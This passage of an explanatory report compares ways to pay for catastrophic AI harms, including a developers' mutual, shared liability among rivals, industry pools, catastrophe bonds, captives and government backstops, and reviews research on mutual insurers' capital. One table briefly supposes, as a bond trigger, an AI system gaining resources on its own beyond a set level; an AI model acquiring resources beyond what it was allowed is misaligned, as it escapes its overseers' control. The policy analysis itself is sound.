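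The mutual would be a group captive that does not seek a profit. Trout and colleagues think it should work closely with established insurers and reinsurers, which have experience with complex claims and large risks, but they do not expect those firms to supply most of the capacity it would need. Most of the money for the mutual's layer would therefore have to come from the AI companies or from a source that the proposal does not identify.

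Trout and colleagues think ordinary AI insurance would prepare the way for a developers' mutual, which would need the same incident data, safety standards and tests. But the mutual would have only a handful of customers and could examine each one closely. They consider technical work to prevent losses the cheapest way to reduce the capital the mutual must hold.

Supporters want to start the insurer before a disaster because insurers tend to withdraw afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism, and airlines and builders whose contracts required that cover had to stop work until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if businesses lost their insurance and stopped using AI. They use economic studies of cyber and terrorist attacks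 as a guide, so the figure illustrates a possible bad case and is not a forecast.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI coauthored the report, but this does not mean that either company supports a mutual, since the report states that only Trout endorses all of its claims. Trout and colleagues call their treatment of catastrophes preliminary and leave a full design to a later paper.

### Making rivals pay after a disaster

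In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, starts with liability instead of insurance. He proposes requiring the other frontier developers to pay the damages that a bankrupt developer could not. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state guaranty funds, through which solvent insurers pay the claims of failed ones.

Suppose one of five frontier developers caused $60 billion of damage but could pay only $25 billion. The other four would owe the remaining $35 billion. Friedman would divide it according to how risky each company is, using a formula with inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI. If the formula gave them shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would pay $14 billion, $10.5 billion, $7 billion and $3.5 billion.

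Friedman expects companies that face such a bill to watch one another. They might share techniques that make AI systems behave as intended, because a rival's safety would affect their own finances. They might also insure one another through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms did, even though those firms compete for clients and could buy liability insurance commercially. He says only that AI companies "might" follow them, since the rule would leave them free to find a better arrangement. If commercial insurers did sell catastrophe cover, their policies would pay first and the rivals would owe money only above that amount.

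Trout thinks Friedman's rule would make the industry's common interest more obvious, but he is unsure that it would be enough. In 1975, Congress similarly required nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents after the fact, but they formed a mutual only after Three Mile Island. This is only one case, and AI developers may respond differently to a possible bill of several billion dollars. Still, the nuclear example supports Trout's preference for making companies pay premiums in advance, since a yearly cost is harder to ignore than a remote one.

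The formula also weakens the reward for being careful. Computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards would owe more than a small, reckless one and could not lower its share by improving those safeguards. It would still gain by helping its rivals avoid a disaster. Even together, the surviving developers could not pay for a disaster as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic. Friedman mentions an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he thinks someone could use an AI system to release a worse virus.

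### Pools for companies that use AI

The proposals above concern the few companies that build the most capable models. Another plan would create a mutual pool for each of several industries, including finance, healthcare and human resources. The members would be vendors of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, and companies above set thresholds would have to join. The pools would compensate people harmed when autonomous systems fail. They are modelled on shipowners' clubs, whose members have shared liabilities since the 19th century.

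Under the plan, each member pays the first $50 million of a loss (the retention), the members share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurance covers anything larger. If a hospital's AI system caused $300 million of harm, the members would share $250 million of it. A large bank could absorb the $50 million retention, but a small hospital group might go bankrupt before its losses reached the shared layer.

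Pools like these would have many more members than a developers' mutual. Some members would have accidents every year, so each pool could learn from its claims and set prices with more confidence. Grouping members by industry would not prevent correlated losses, because most deployments rely on the same three model suppliers. A fault in one model could lead to claims from hundreds of hospitals at once, and from banks in their own pool the same week.

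Reinsurers would also have to cover losses above $500 million, roughly the limit of commercial cover for AI developers. They might be more willing to back a large group of hospitals than a single developer if the contracts capped what they would pay for a fault in a shared model. But that cap would leave the pool short of reinsurance in its worst year.

### Members, cover and money

The designs differ most in who would have to pay, and when.

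| Proposal | Who takes part | What it covers | Who supplies the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, compulsory insurance | A few frontier developers | Specific catastrophes, to about $2 billion or more for each developer | Members, through premiums |
| Trout and colleagues, a tower | Frontier developers | One layer of a catastrophic loss | Mostly members for the mutual's layer; bond investors, rivals and the state for others |
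| Dattani, a mutual that sets and enforces standards | Frontier developers | Risks from frontier AI | Members |
| Friedman, shared residual liability | All frontier developers | Damages that a bankrupt developer cannot pay | Surviving rivals, after the disaster |
| Industry pools | AI vendors and deployers above a threshold | Harm from autonomous systems | Members up to $500 million, then reinsurers |

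Four of the five designs would do little for an ordinary business. A retailer whose AI agent made an expensive mistake would still depend on its existing policies, or on a claim against the developer if those policies excluded failures that originated in the model. A developers' mutual whose policies covered such claims could make them easier to collect, but Trout's version would cover only specific catastrophes.

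The definition of a frontier developer would determine who had to pay. Trout wants to include only a few companies and suggests that smaller ones might carry less cover, in proportion to their activity. Friedman leaves the rules on membership and on which disasters count to his longer paper. A narrow definition keeps small companies out of an expensive scheme but leaves fewer members to share a loss. Companies just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, or to dispute how regulators measure their models.

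Friedman's summary sets no maximum on what the surviving developers might owe, so investors and lenders would have to consider that a company with a perfect safety record could have to pay for another developer's disaster. A cap would make the obligation easier to plan for and insure, but the victims or the state would then bear any losses above it. Trout and colleagues also have not settled how to divide the cost. They describe the proportions in their diagram of the tower as illustrative, so it is unclear whether the mutual's layer would be $5 billion or $50 billion.

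The largest gap in Trout's design is funding for the first few years. With five members paying a total of $800 million a year, the mutual would need two and a half years of premiums to pay one full claim of $2 billion. If a single weakness led all five to claim in full, the mutual would need $10 billion, or twelve and a half years of premiums. It would also need an "A" rating before its policies could satisfy the law, and a new insurer with no surplus would struggle to get one. The members could solve this by paying in several billion dollars at the start, but Trout's outline gives no figure for this contribution and does not say how they would divide it.

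## The case for other payers: investors, the developers themselves and the state

A developers' mutual would have to collect several billion dollars from a handful of companies before it could pay its first large claim. Insurance companies, bond investors, the richest developers and governments already have money on that scale. Each has supporters who think it could cover AI disasters without a mutual, or at least pay the losses that a mutual's members cannot.

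### Commercial insurers

An ordinary insurer has a large advantage over an AI mutual, because most of its policies have nothing to do with AI. Take a reinsurer that sells 20 policies against 20 different disasters, including a Florida hurricane, a Japanese earthquake and an AI failure. Each policy has a 1 in 100 chance each year of paying out $1 billion. If the disasters are independent, the chance of two or more in one year is about 1 in 60, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 1,000. Under the 1 in 200 rule, the reinsurer must be able to pay two claims, so $2 billion of premiums and capital can back $20 billion of cover. If capital costs 8 percent a year, the reinsurer needs a premium of about $17 million a policy, compared with about $83 million for the insurer with only one $1 billion policy.

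Some specialists expect commercial cover for AI to grow without special help. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market could develop as it did for cyber risk. Gregory Allen cites them in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Several insurers began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help.

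Allen points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from narrow policies into a mainstream product. The new AI policies have limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60 insurance groups filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests. Having many insurers also doesn't guarantee payment. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims.

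AI also fits the 20-policy example badly, because a fault in a widely used model could lead to claims under the reinsurer's cyber, technology and general liability policies at the same time as the claim against the developer. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public materials. It found no product that covered the losses that would build up across many insurers if a model supplier failed. The paper argues that no customer would accept a premium large enough to pay for the worst case.

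### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Investors outside the insurance industry also take on disaster risk for a fee. A catastrophe bond pays its buyers a high return, but they lose some or all of the money they put in if a defined disaster happens. The buyers are mostly hedge funds and other large institutions, which together have far more money than insurers do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, turned to such bonds for earthquake insurance in 2020, according to an article that Trout cites.

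Reti and Weil propose using them for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Their bond would work as follows:

1. A frontier developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon, which does the job of an insurance premium.
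4. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors bear the loss.
5. If no such event happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

This solves the problem a new mutual would face in its first years, because the full amount is in the vehicle on the first day and no insurer or fellow member has to find it after a disaster. Investors who lose their money also gain no claim on the developer.

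The price is high. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected yearly loss plus that loss times a "risk multiple", the investors' reward for uncertainty. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher figures for new or poorly understood dangers. For AI, they assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the bond's value a year and a multiple of 4 to 6:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

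A developer with a $100 million bond would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year. After seven to ten years without a disaster, it would have paid investors as much as the bond could pay out and would get none of it back, whereas a mutual could keep or return the money left over. Insurers quoted Trout premiums of 6 to 10 percent of coverage. He regards anything higher as exorbitant and gives 0.05 to 0.5 percent as the usual price for cyber insurance.

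The first bonds would also be small. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers each paying about $10 million a year would together support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most a quarter of the $2 billion that Trout would require of each developer. They call their estimate a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made bonds compulsory and more companies joined.

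#### What would trigger a payment

The contract has to say exactly which events cost investors their money. Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | It matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining resources above a set level on its own | Payment can be fast | The event may not match the harm done |
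| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which company was at fault | Each developer has less reason to be careful, because others share the cost |

They suggest combining them. A measurable event might move the money into escrow, where it would stay until a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

Leung and colleagues think the lack of an accepted trigger is the main reason no AI catastrophe bond has formed. Wind speed is a fair guide to hurricane damage, but no such measure exists for AI. A model supplier might go offline for two days and cause little harm, or stay online while a subtle fault corrupted medical records in hundreds of hospitals. A bond triggered by an outage would pay in the first case and not in the second. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Using a court award as the trigger removes most of it but brings back the delay.

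#### How the price could reward safety

Reti and Weil want part of the coupon to depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, similar to a credit rating. A developer with better safeguards would pay less. Reti and Weil would build the index from the work of organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute. Developers would also have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits before investors would buy.

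The financial reward would be small at first. If a better score cut the coupon on a $100 million bond from 14 percent to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. The audits might change developers' behaviour more than the discount would, at least until the bonds were much larger.

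Reti and Weil also think the market would reveal information. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, they argue, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale would be hard to interpret, because investors might also stay away if they could not understand the product.

An AI disaster would probably also push down the shares of AI companies, which many investors own. The leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on the stock market, and an AI bond would not have that advantage. Reti and Weil reply that investors could bet against technology shares while holding the bond, so that a gain on one would offset a loss on the other. The bet would cost money, so investors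 would presumably want a higher coupon.

#### The replies from the insurance side

Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds as a possible way to pay for AI disasters but expect little from them. One reason is that the bonds are fully collateralised, so investors must put up a dollar for every dollar of cover, while the reinsurer with 20 unrelated policies needed about ten cents. Even in cyber insurance, a much more established market, bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover.

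Trout and colleagues also doubt that the bond market could find the right price by itself. AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone still has to do the costly work of assessing the risk before a bond can be sold. The bonds would therefore need the same standards and audits as an insurer would.

The cost objection is weaker where nobody sells reinsurance, which is roughly the case today for cover above $500 million. The objection about expertise is harder to answer. An index built by outside testers might supply some of that expertise, but the testers would not have the help of the developers' own engineers.

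### Developers that insure themselves

The richest developers could pay for their own accidents, either from their general funds or through a pure captive. Insurance Journal (2025), summarising the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive. An undated OpenAI job advert, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, makes the new manager responsible for evaluating captives, including where to base one and how much capital it would need. OpenAI had apparently not decided whether to set one up when it wrote the advert.

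Oil and gas companies pioneered captives five decades ago to cover dangers such as spills, which were hard to insure. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 now exist, with about $240 billion in premiums, almost a fifth more than two years earlier. Michael Serricchio of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, expects "explosive growth" in their use for data centres, some of which are too big for ordinary insurers. This growth mostly concerns buildings, construction and similar risks. It shows that AI companies and their partners are comfortable with captives, but liability claims, unlike the loss of a data centre, have no known maximum cost.

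A captive offers a single company considerable advantages. It can invest the premiums, and the parent keeps whatever is left in a year with few claims. The credit rating firm AM Best, cited by Naik, says the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years. Trout would not let companies use captives to meet a legal insurance requirement, but accepts that captives avoid insurers' markups, face fewer filing rules, can tailor their cover and can buy reinsurance directly. A captive also keeps the developer's trade secrets inside the company, whereas a mutual might let rivals' engineers examine the developer's records after an accident.

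A careful developer also avoids paying for careless ones. Suppose five developers each want $2 billion of cover. One has a 1 in 500 chance of needing it each year, and the other four each have a 1 in 100 chance. The careful developer's expected claims are $4 million a year and the others' are $20 million each, which makes $84 million in total. If the mutual cannot tell its members apart and splits the cost equally, the careful developer pays $16.8 million a year, more than four times its own expected claims. If it leaves, the average cost for the remaining members rises to $20 million.

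However, self-insurance is expensive if the developer actually sets the money aside. A captive holding $2 billion would cost its parent $160 million a year if the parent could earn 8 percent elsewhere. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in the bank may feel that it bears no such cost, but then it is relying on cash it might spend before a court awards damages. A captive with enough capital could solve that problem without the participation of rivals, provided its regulator did not let it lend the money back to the parent.

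Developers can also use contracts to limit what they owe. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Other model providers have comparable terms. Such caps make self-insurance easier by moving losses to deployers, but they do not bind injured strangers, who never signed the contract.

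Allen describes a captive as only "a balance sheet partition". It moves money around within a company and adds nothing to the cover that anyone else can buy. Victims might still collect a $40 billion judgment from a developer worth $500 billion, but they would get almost nothing if the same judgment fell on a small developer with a $50 million captive.

### Governments as the last payer

A government usually pays for part of a major disaster, whether or not it has promised to. It cannot credibly say beforehand that it will refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the state should therefore make its promise explicit and charge for it. Most other proposals would have private money cover losses first and the state cover losses above that.

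#### Stetler's three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. Above that, the industry would run a pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would sell reinsurance for rare, extreme events. Stetler draws on crop insurance, flood reinsurance, medical malpractice, terrorism and the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that shares the cost of nuclear accidents between operators and the state.

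Stetler argues that regulation, lawsuits and voluntary guidelines cannot cope with harms that are very unlikely and very large. Under his plan, a developer would have to meet safety conditions to qualify for cover, and the government could change those conditions as it learned more. Unlike Trout's mutual, Stetler's industry pool would deal with the ordinary accidents that happen every year, so it would have claims to learn from.

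*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes the nuclear law as its model but applies it to uses such as medical software and self-driving vehicles, which may harm one patient or passenger at a time.

#### Allen's staged backstop

Allen wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but not start it yet. He first wants the government to collect data on AI incidents and state regulators to identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. Without that information, he argues, Congress would be guessing at the terms. His paper, which also makes a recommendation about independent checks on AI systems, received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such checks.

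Drawing on the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, Allen sketches a backstop with three layers. Private payers would cover about the first $500 million. An industry pool in the low tens of billions, financed by charging companies after a disaster, would pay next, and the government would pay above that. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the industry pool paid $20 billion, the government would owe about $79.5 billion. Allen cares less about the exact figures than about the order, because companies that pay first keep a reason to prevent the loss.

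He also warns against copying the nuclear law too closely. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and one defect could cause harm in thousands of places at once. The law would therefore need to define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

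Governments have usually created such schemes after a disaster. In 1993, after bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market, Britain set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurance pool with state support. Congress passed its terrorism insurance law the year after the attacks of September 2001. The nuclear law is an exception, passed before the first commercial accident at a time when utilities could not get the insurance they wanted. Leung and colleagues consider a federal AI backstop the least likely of six arrangements to form soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

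Allen's plan also depends on data that may not help much, because records of chatbot errors are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing an exercise from the terrorism programme. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would give a mutual or a backstop some figures to start from, though insurers would be estimating losses from events that nobody has seen.

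#### Trout's fee for each training run

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes leaving insurers out of the largest risks. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run above a set amount of "effective compute" (the number of calculations, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses them). In return, the government would cover the damage if the resulting model caused a disaster.

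The government would set the fees using a yearly survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents say whether a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and predict how many others will say yes. If they predict on average that 20 percent will say yes and 40 percent do, each "yes" earns ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.69 points, and each "no" earns ln(0.60/0.80), or about −0.29. Under Prelec's assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

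That expectation could fail in a small industry where everybody knows everybody. Trout would therefore make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine those who colluded, reward whistleblowers and ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

He would spend the fees partly on safety research, using a matching formula called Quadratic Financing. Under this formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government would supply $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would receive (√4)² = $4 million and the government would add nothing. The formula rewards rivals for paying for research together, which is one of the main things supporters want a mutual to achieve.

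The programme would have an end date or would gradually make private companies carry more of the risk. If AI caused human extinction, the government could not pay either, as Trout points out. The fees could still make extinction less likely.

### Why a free promise is dangerous

Critics of government backstops worry that companies will take less care if taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes. Consider a developer that could pay at most $25 billion and has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $60 billion disaster. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would cut that chance to 1 percent.

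| | Developer's average yearly saving from the safeguard | Is it worth $100 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop; developer pays up to $25 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Free backstop above $5 billion | $50 million | No |
| Backstop above $5 billion, with a fee equal to the expected cost | $600 million | Yes |

If the government's backstop were free, the developer would not buy the safeguard, even though the safeguard would save society an average of $600 million a year. A fee of $1.1 billion a year without the safeguard and $550 million with it would give the developer good reason to buy it.

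Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. Carpenter and colleagues describe a less generous arrangement. Insurers first pay a deductible based on their premiums, and when total insured losses stay below thresholds set in law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial policies. But businesses in general pay those surcharges, and the Treasury has no duty to recover its spending after the very largest losses, when the risk to taxpayers is greatest.

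A fee gives companies poor incentives if it ignores how careful each one is. Trout thinks compensation funds with flat charges, such as the American oil spill fund, which is financed by a tax on each barrel, produce the worst incentives and make sense only alongside strict regulation. His own proposal could have a milder version of the same fault. He recommends tying the fee to effective compute, which would reward a developer for training a smaller model, but the fee would reward better safeguards only if the experts' estimates distinguished between companies.

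Companies may expect a rescue even if the state refuses a backstop, so refusing one would not remove the problem. That is the best argument for making the promise explicit and charging for it. Allen's backstop would pay nothing if the private market turned out to work, and he concludes that it would then cost nothing. But a free promise could make developers less careful from the day it became law.

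### What each view leaves for a mutual

These proposals give a mutual very different jobs, and several give it none.

| View | What a mutual would be for |
|---|---|
| Trout, compulsory insurance | All the cover that the law requires, about $2 billion or more for each developer |
| Trout and colleagues, the tower | One layer of a catastrophic loss |
| Allen, staged backstop | Possibly the industry's layer, up to the low tens of billions |
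| Stetler, three tiers | Possibly the industry's pool, for recurring losses but not catastrophes |
| Leung and colleagues | Routine losses in an industry whose members use AI in similar ways, with reinsurance above |
| Abraham and Sharkey, commercial insurance | None |
| Reti and Weil, catastrophe bonds | None, because each developer issues its own bond |
| Self-insurance | None for the richest developers |
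| Trout, fee for each training run | None for risks that no private insurer can carry |

Trout gives different answers in the table because he is discussing losses of different sizes. A $2 billion mutual could exist alongside a state that covers a $500 billion disaster. A mutual could also issue a bond for all its members and use the investors' money while its own surplus was still small.

Stetler's pool would be the easiest to finance, because its members would make claims every year and could adjust their contributions as they learned. But it would also do the least to cover the losses that commercial insurers refuse. A mutual that took on Trout's or Allen's layer would have to raise between $2 billion and tens of billions of dollars, without selling shares, for an event that might not happen for decades.

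## Does having no shareholders limit a mutual's capital?

Established American mutuals hold more capital for their size than stock insurers do. But they have no shares to sell, and they seem to take longer than stock insurers to replace capital after a large loss. An AI developers' mutual would also face the separate difficulty of raising the first billions it needs.

### Owners, customers and managers

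An insurer's customers pay premiums up front and may not make claims until years later. In the meantime, shareholders can gain by taking large dividends or making risky investments. They keep the profit if the investments succeed, but some customers' claims go unpaid if the company fails. In a mutual the customers are the owners, so they have much less to gain from such risks.

Mutuals have more trouble than stock insurers controlling their managers. An investor who thinks a stock insurer is badly run can buy enough shares to replace its managers, but nobody can buy a mutual that way. The economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith described this trade-off in 1981, and *Mutual versus Stock Insurers* (Laux and Muermann 2007) contrasts it with a theory of how the two kinds of insurer raise money. Trout's point that members' knowledge helps a mutual set accurate premiums draws on a 1985 article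 by Henry Hansmann. The same knowledge also leaves less room for fraud.

These arguments apply fairly well to a handful of large companies. A State Farm driver has a tiny stake in the company and little reason to study its accounts. If five AI developers formed a mutual, each would own about a fifth of it and could send a director to its board and afford to check its books. Managers would have less freedom to waste money than they do in a mutual with millions of members.

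### Sharing losses that arrive together

*Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk* (Doherty and Dionne, 1993) compares two contracts for correlated losses. In the conventional one, the customer pays a fixed premium and the insurer takes on all the risk. The other separates losses particular to each customer from losses common to the whole group.

Suppose 100 hospitals each want insurance against a $10 million loss. In nine years out of ten, two of them have a loss, and claims come to $20 million. In the tenth year, a fault in software they all use causes 20 losses, and claims come to $200 million. A stock insurer that charged a fixed premium would need $200 million available every year, mostly from shareholders. A mutual could instead collect $2 million from each hospital at the start of the year and return whatever it did not pay out in claims. Each hospital would get back $1.8 million in an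 ordinary year, so its cover would cost $200,000. In the bad year it would get nothing back, and its cover would cost the full $2 million. The mutual could pay every claim without money from outside investors.

Doherty and Dionne conclude that separating the two risks leads to more insurance when customers' losses are correlated. They had made a similar argument in an earlier paper about the liability insurance crisis of the time, finding that mutuals appear to do better than stock insurers when insurers cannot estimate what their total losses might be. They added that the advantage comes from how the contract divides the risk, not from the insurer's legal form. A stock insurer could therefore gain it by selling policies that pay a refund when the group has a good year, while a mutual that charged a fixed premium and never adjusted it would not.

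Like the hospitals, AI developers could face a shared fault and cannot predict their total losses, but there are far fewer of them. If one of five members owed $2 billion, the five could pay $400 million each. If the same weakness made all five owe $2 billion each, every member would in effect pay its own claim, even if they had agreed to share losses.

### Paying for cover and ownership at once

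Laux and Muermann argue that a mutual can sometimes raise more capital than a stock insurer, because a stock insurer's shareholders must invest before it sells any policies. If shareholders invest $2 billion and managers waste 5 percent of it on perks or poor projects, the shareholders can get back only $1.9 billion. They will therefore invest only if they expect premiums high enough to make up the missing $100 million.

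But once the money is in the company, customers can bargain for a lower price. The shareholders will accept any deal that leaves them with at least $1.9 billion on average, because they would get no more by closing the company. They can foresee this, so they invest less in the first place.

The customers could fill the gap by buying shares themselves, and might accept a poor return in exchange for safer insurance. But each customer would do better to let the others buy the shares, so too few would buy them. A mutual avoids both problems because nobody can buy its insurance without also contributing capital. If managers waste nothing, mutuals and shareholder-owned insurers can raise the same amount of capital.

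A mutual can also start without outside money if it has enough members. If the insurer with 10,000 small policies were a mutual, it could charge each customer $1,300 to raise enough for a 1-in-200 year. It would then return an average of $300 to each customer. A stock insurer with no capital could charge the same price, but its shareholders would keep the $300.

The method works badly for small groups. With 100 members paying $1,300 each, the mutual would have $130,000, enough for one $100,000 claim. It would run short about one year in four. Five developers would each have to contribute $400 million upfront to cover a single $2 billion claim.

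Laux and Muermann assume many identical customers, independent losses and members who do not mind if their refunds vary. AI developers differ greatly in size, would probably have correlated losses, and might mind a great deal if a rival's accident used up their $400 million. When Laux and Muermann instead assume that members dislike varying refunds, a stake in the mutual becomes worth less to its members. They expect stock insurers to have the advantage where shareholders can spread their risks widely and control managers, conditions that large modern stock markets meet fairly well.

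Their point about bargaining fits AI better. A stock insurer that covered only frontier developers would have perhaps five customers, who could press it hard for lower prices once its shareholders had paid in their money. A law that forced developers to buy insurance would weaken their position, though they could still make insurers compete for their business. A large reinsurer would also be harder to press, because it could use its capital to insure something else.

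### How much capital mutuals hold

The most detailed recent figures come from *Capital Constraints and Risk Shifting* (2021), by Drexler and King, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They studied the accounts of 969 American property and casualty insurers from 2004 to 2018.

| | Mutual insurers | Stock insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insurers | 280 | 689 |
| Median assets | $41 million | $107 million |
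| Average capital as a share of assets | 49 percent | 42 percent |
| Average capital as a multiple of the regulatory minimum | 12 | 9 |
| Lost capital regained after two years | Almost none | 18 percent |
| Lost capital regained after three years | 20 percent | 40 percent |

The mutuals had more capital by both measures. They may have saved more because they knew lost capital would be hard to replace. Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, found that stock insurers' claims varied more from year to year than mutuals' and that stock insurers did relatively more business in risky states and types of insurance. Mutuals therefore tend to hold more capital against less variable losses.

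The gap looks much smaller when surplus is compared with premiums instead of assets. Intelligent Insurer's *Mutual insurers in good shape with higher capital adequacy ratios* reports that in 2018 mutuals had $1.23 of surplus for each dollar of premiums after reinsurance, and stock insurers had $1.20. The figures come from a study by the broker Aon and NAMIC, the mutuals' trade association, which has an interest in showing that its members are sound. Still, neither set of figures suggests that established mutuals are short of capital.

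### How quickly they recover

It is hard to measure how insurers respond to a loss of capital, since an insurer may be short of capital because its managers like taking risks. Drexler and King therefore studied the effect of claims, which depend largely on hurricanes and other events that managers cannot control. They first estimated that when a year's claims rose by one percentage point of premiums, an insurer's liabilities rose by about 0.12 percentage points of assets. They then followed each insurer's capital, as a share of its assets, for three more years.

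Suppose heavy claims cut the ratio of capital to assets by 10 percentage points at both an average mutual and an average stock insurer. The mutual's ratio would fall from 49 to 39 percent and recover to about 41 percent after three years. The stock insurer's would fall from 42 to 32 percent and recover to about 36 percent in the same period. The mutual would recover more slowly but would still have the higher ratio.

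The difference in speed is uncertain. After three years, mutuals still had about 80 percent of the loss to make up (standard error 11 points), while stock insurers had 60 percent (standard error 10 points). If the two groups are independent, the 20-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The pattern does fit the theory, though, and it appears in each of the three years.

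The gap in recovery comes mostly from larger companies. Among insurers with less than $70 million in assets, mutuals and stock insurers recovered at about the same rate. PropertyCasualty360's *P-C Stock, Mutual Insurers' Performances Differ* (2004) reports that smaller mutuals tended to do better than smaller stock insurers in a comparison by the firm Conning. A developers' mutual would need billions of dollars, so the slower recovery of large mutuals is more relevant.

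Even stock insurers did not routinely raise capital by selling shares. Drexler and King could identify only 95 share issues over the whole period, excluding initial public offerings, and the 118 listed insurers made 76 of them. Private owners probably made many other capital contributions that nobody reported.

Mutuals used reinsurance to make up for some of the capital they had lost, increasing it about twice as much as stock insurers did and keeping it high for longer. This would be harder for a developers' mutual because cover for AI developers is already limited to around $500 million, and reinsurers would probably offer less, or charge more, after a large AI claim.

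Mutuals also made riskier investments after a loss. For each percentage point rise in their liabilities relative to assets, they moved a further 0.34 percent of their assets into junk bonds, shares and investments such as hedge funds. Stock insurers showed no significant change. The effect was strongest among mutuals that had borrowed heavily through surplus notes, and Drexler and King think these mutuals were gambling at their lenders' expense. The same behaviour would be especially dangerous for an AI mutual that owned technology shares, because an AI disaster could cut the value of those shares just as members made claims.

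A mutual that recovers slowly from losses may still keep insuring its members. *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* followed American insurers in eight types of insurance from 1984 to 1991, a period that included the liability crisis. It found that stock insurers were more likely than mutuals to cut back when business became unprofitable. A possible reason is that a stock insurer can protect its capital by leaving a market, but a mutual's owners would lose cover they need.

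### Why some mutuals become stock insurers

Some mutuals convert into stock companies, a process called demutualisation. If they do so because they need money, that is further evidence of a limit on mutuals' capital. Viswanathan and Cummins (2003), in *Ownership Structure Changes in the Insurance Industry*, examined the finances of American mutuals that converted. They name access to capital as the main motive and found support for it among both property and casualty insurers and life and health insurers. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010), in *The Demise of the Mutual Organizational Form*, studied American life insurers, which were once split about equally between mutuals and stock companies and are now mostly stock companies. They found that efficiency, access to capital and lower taxes all contributed to the change.

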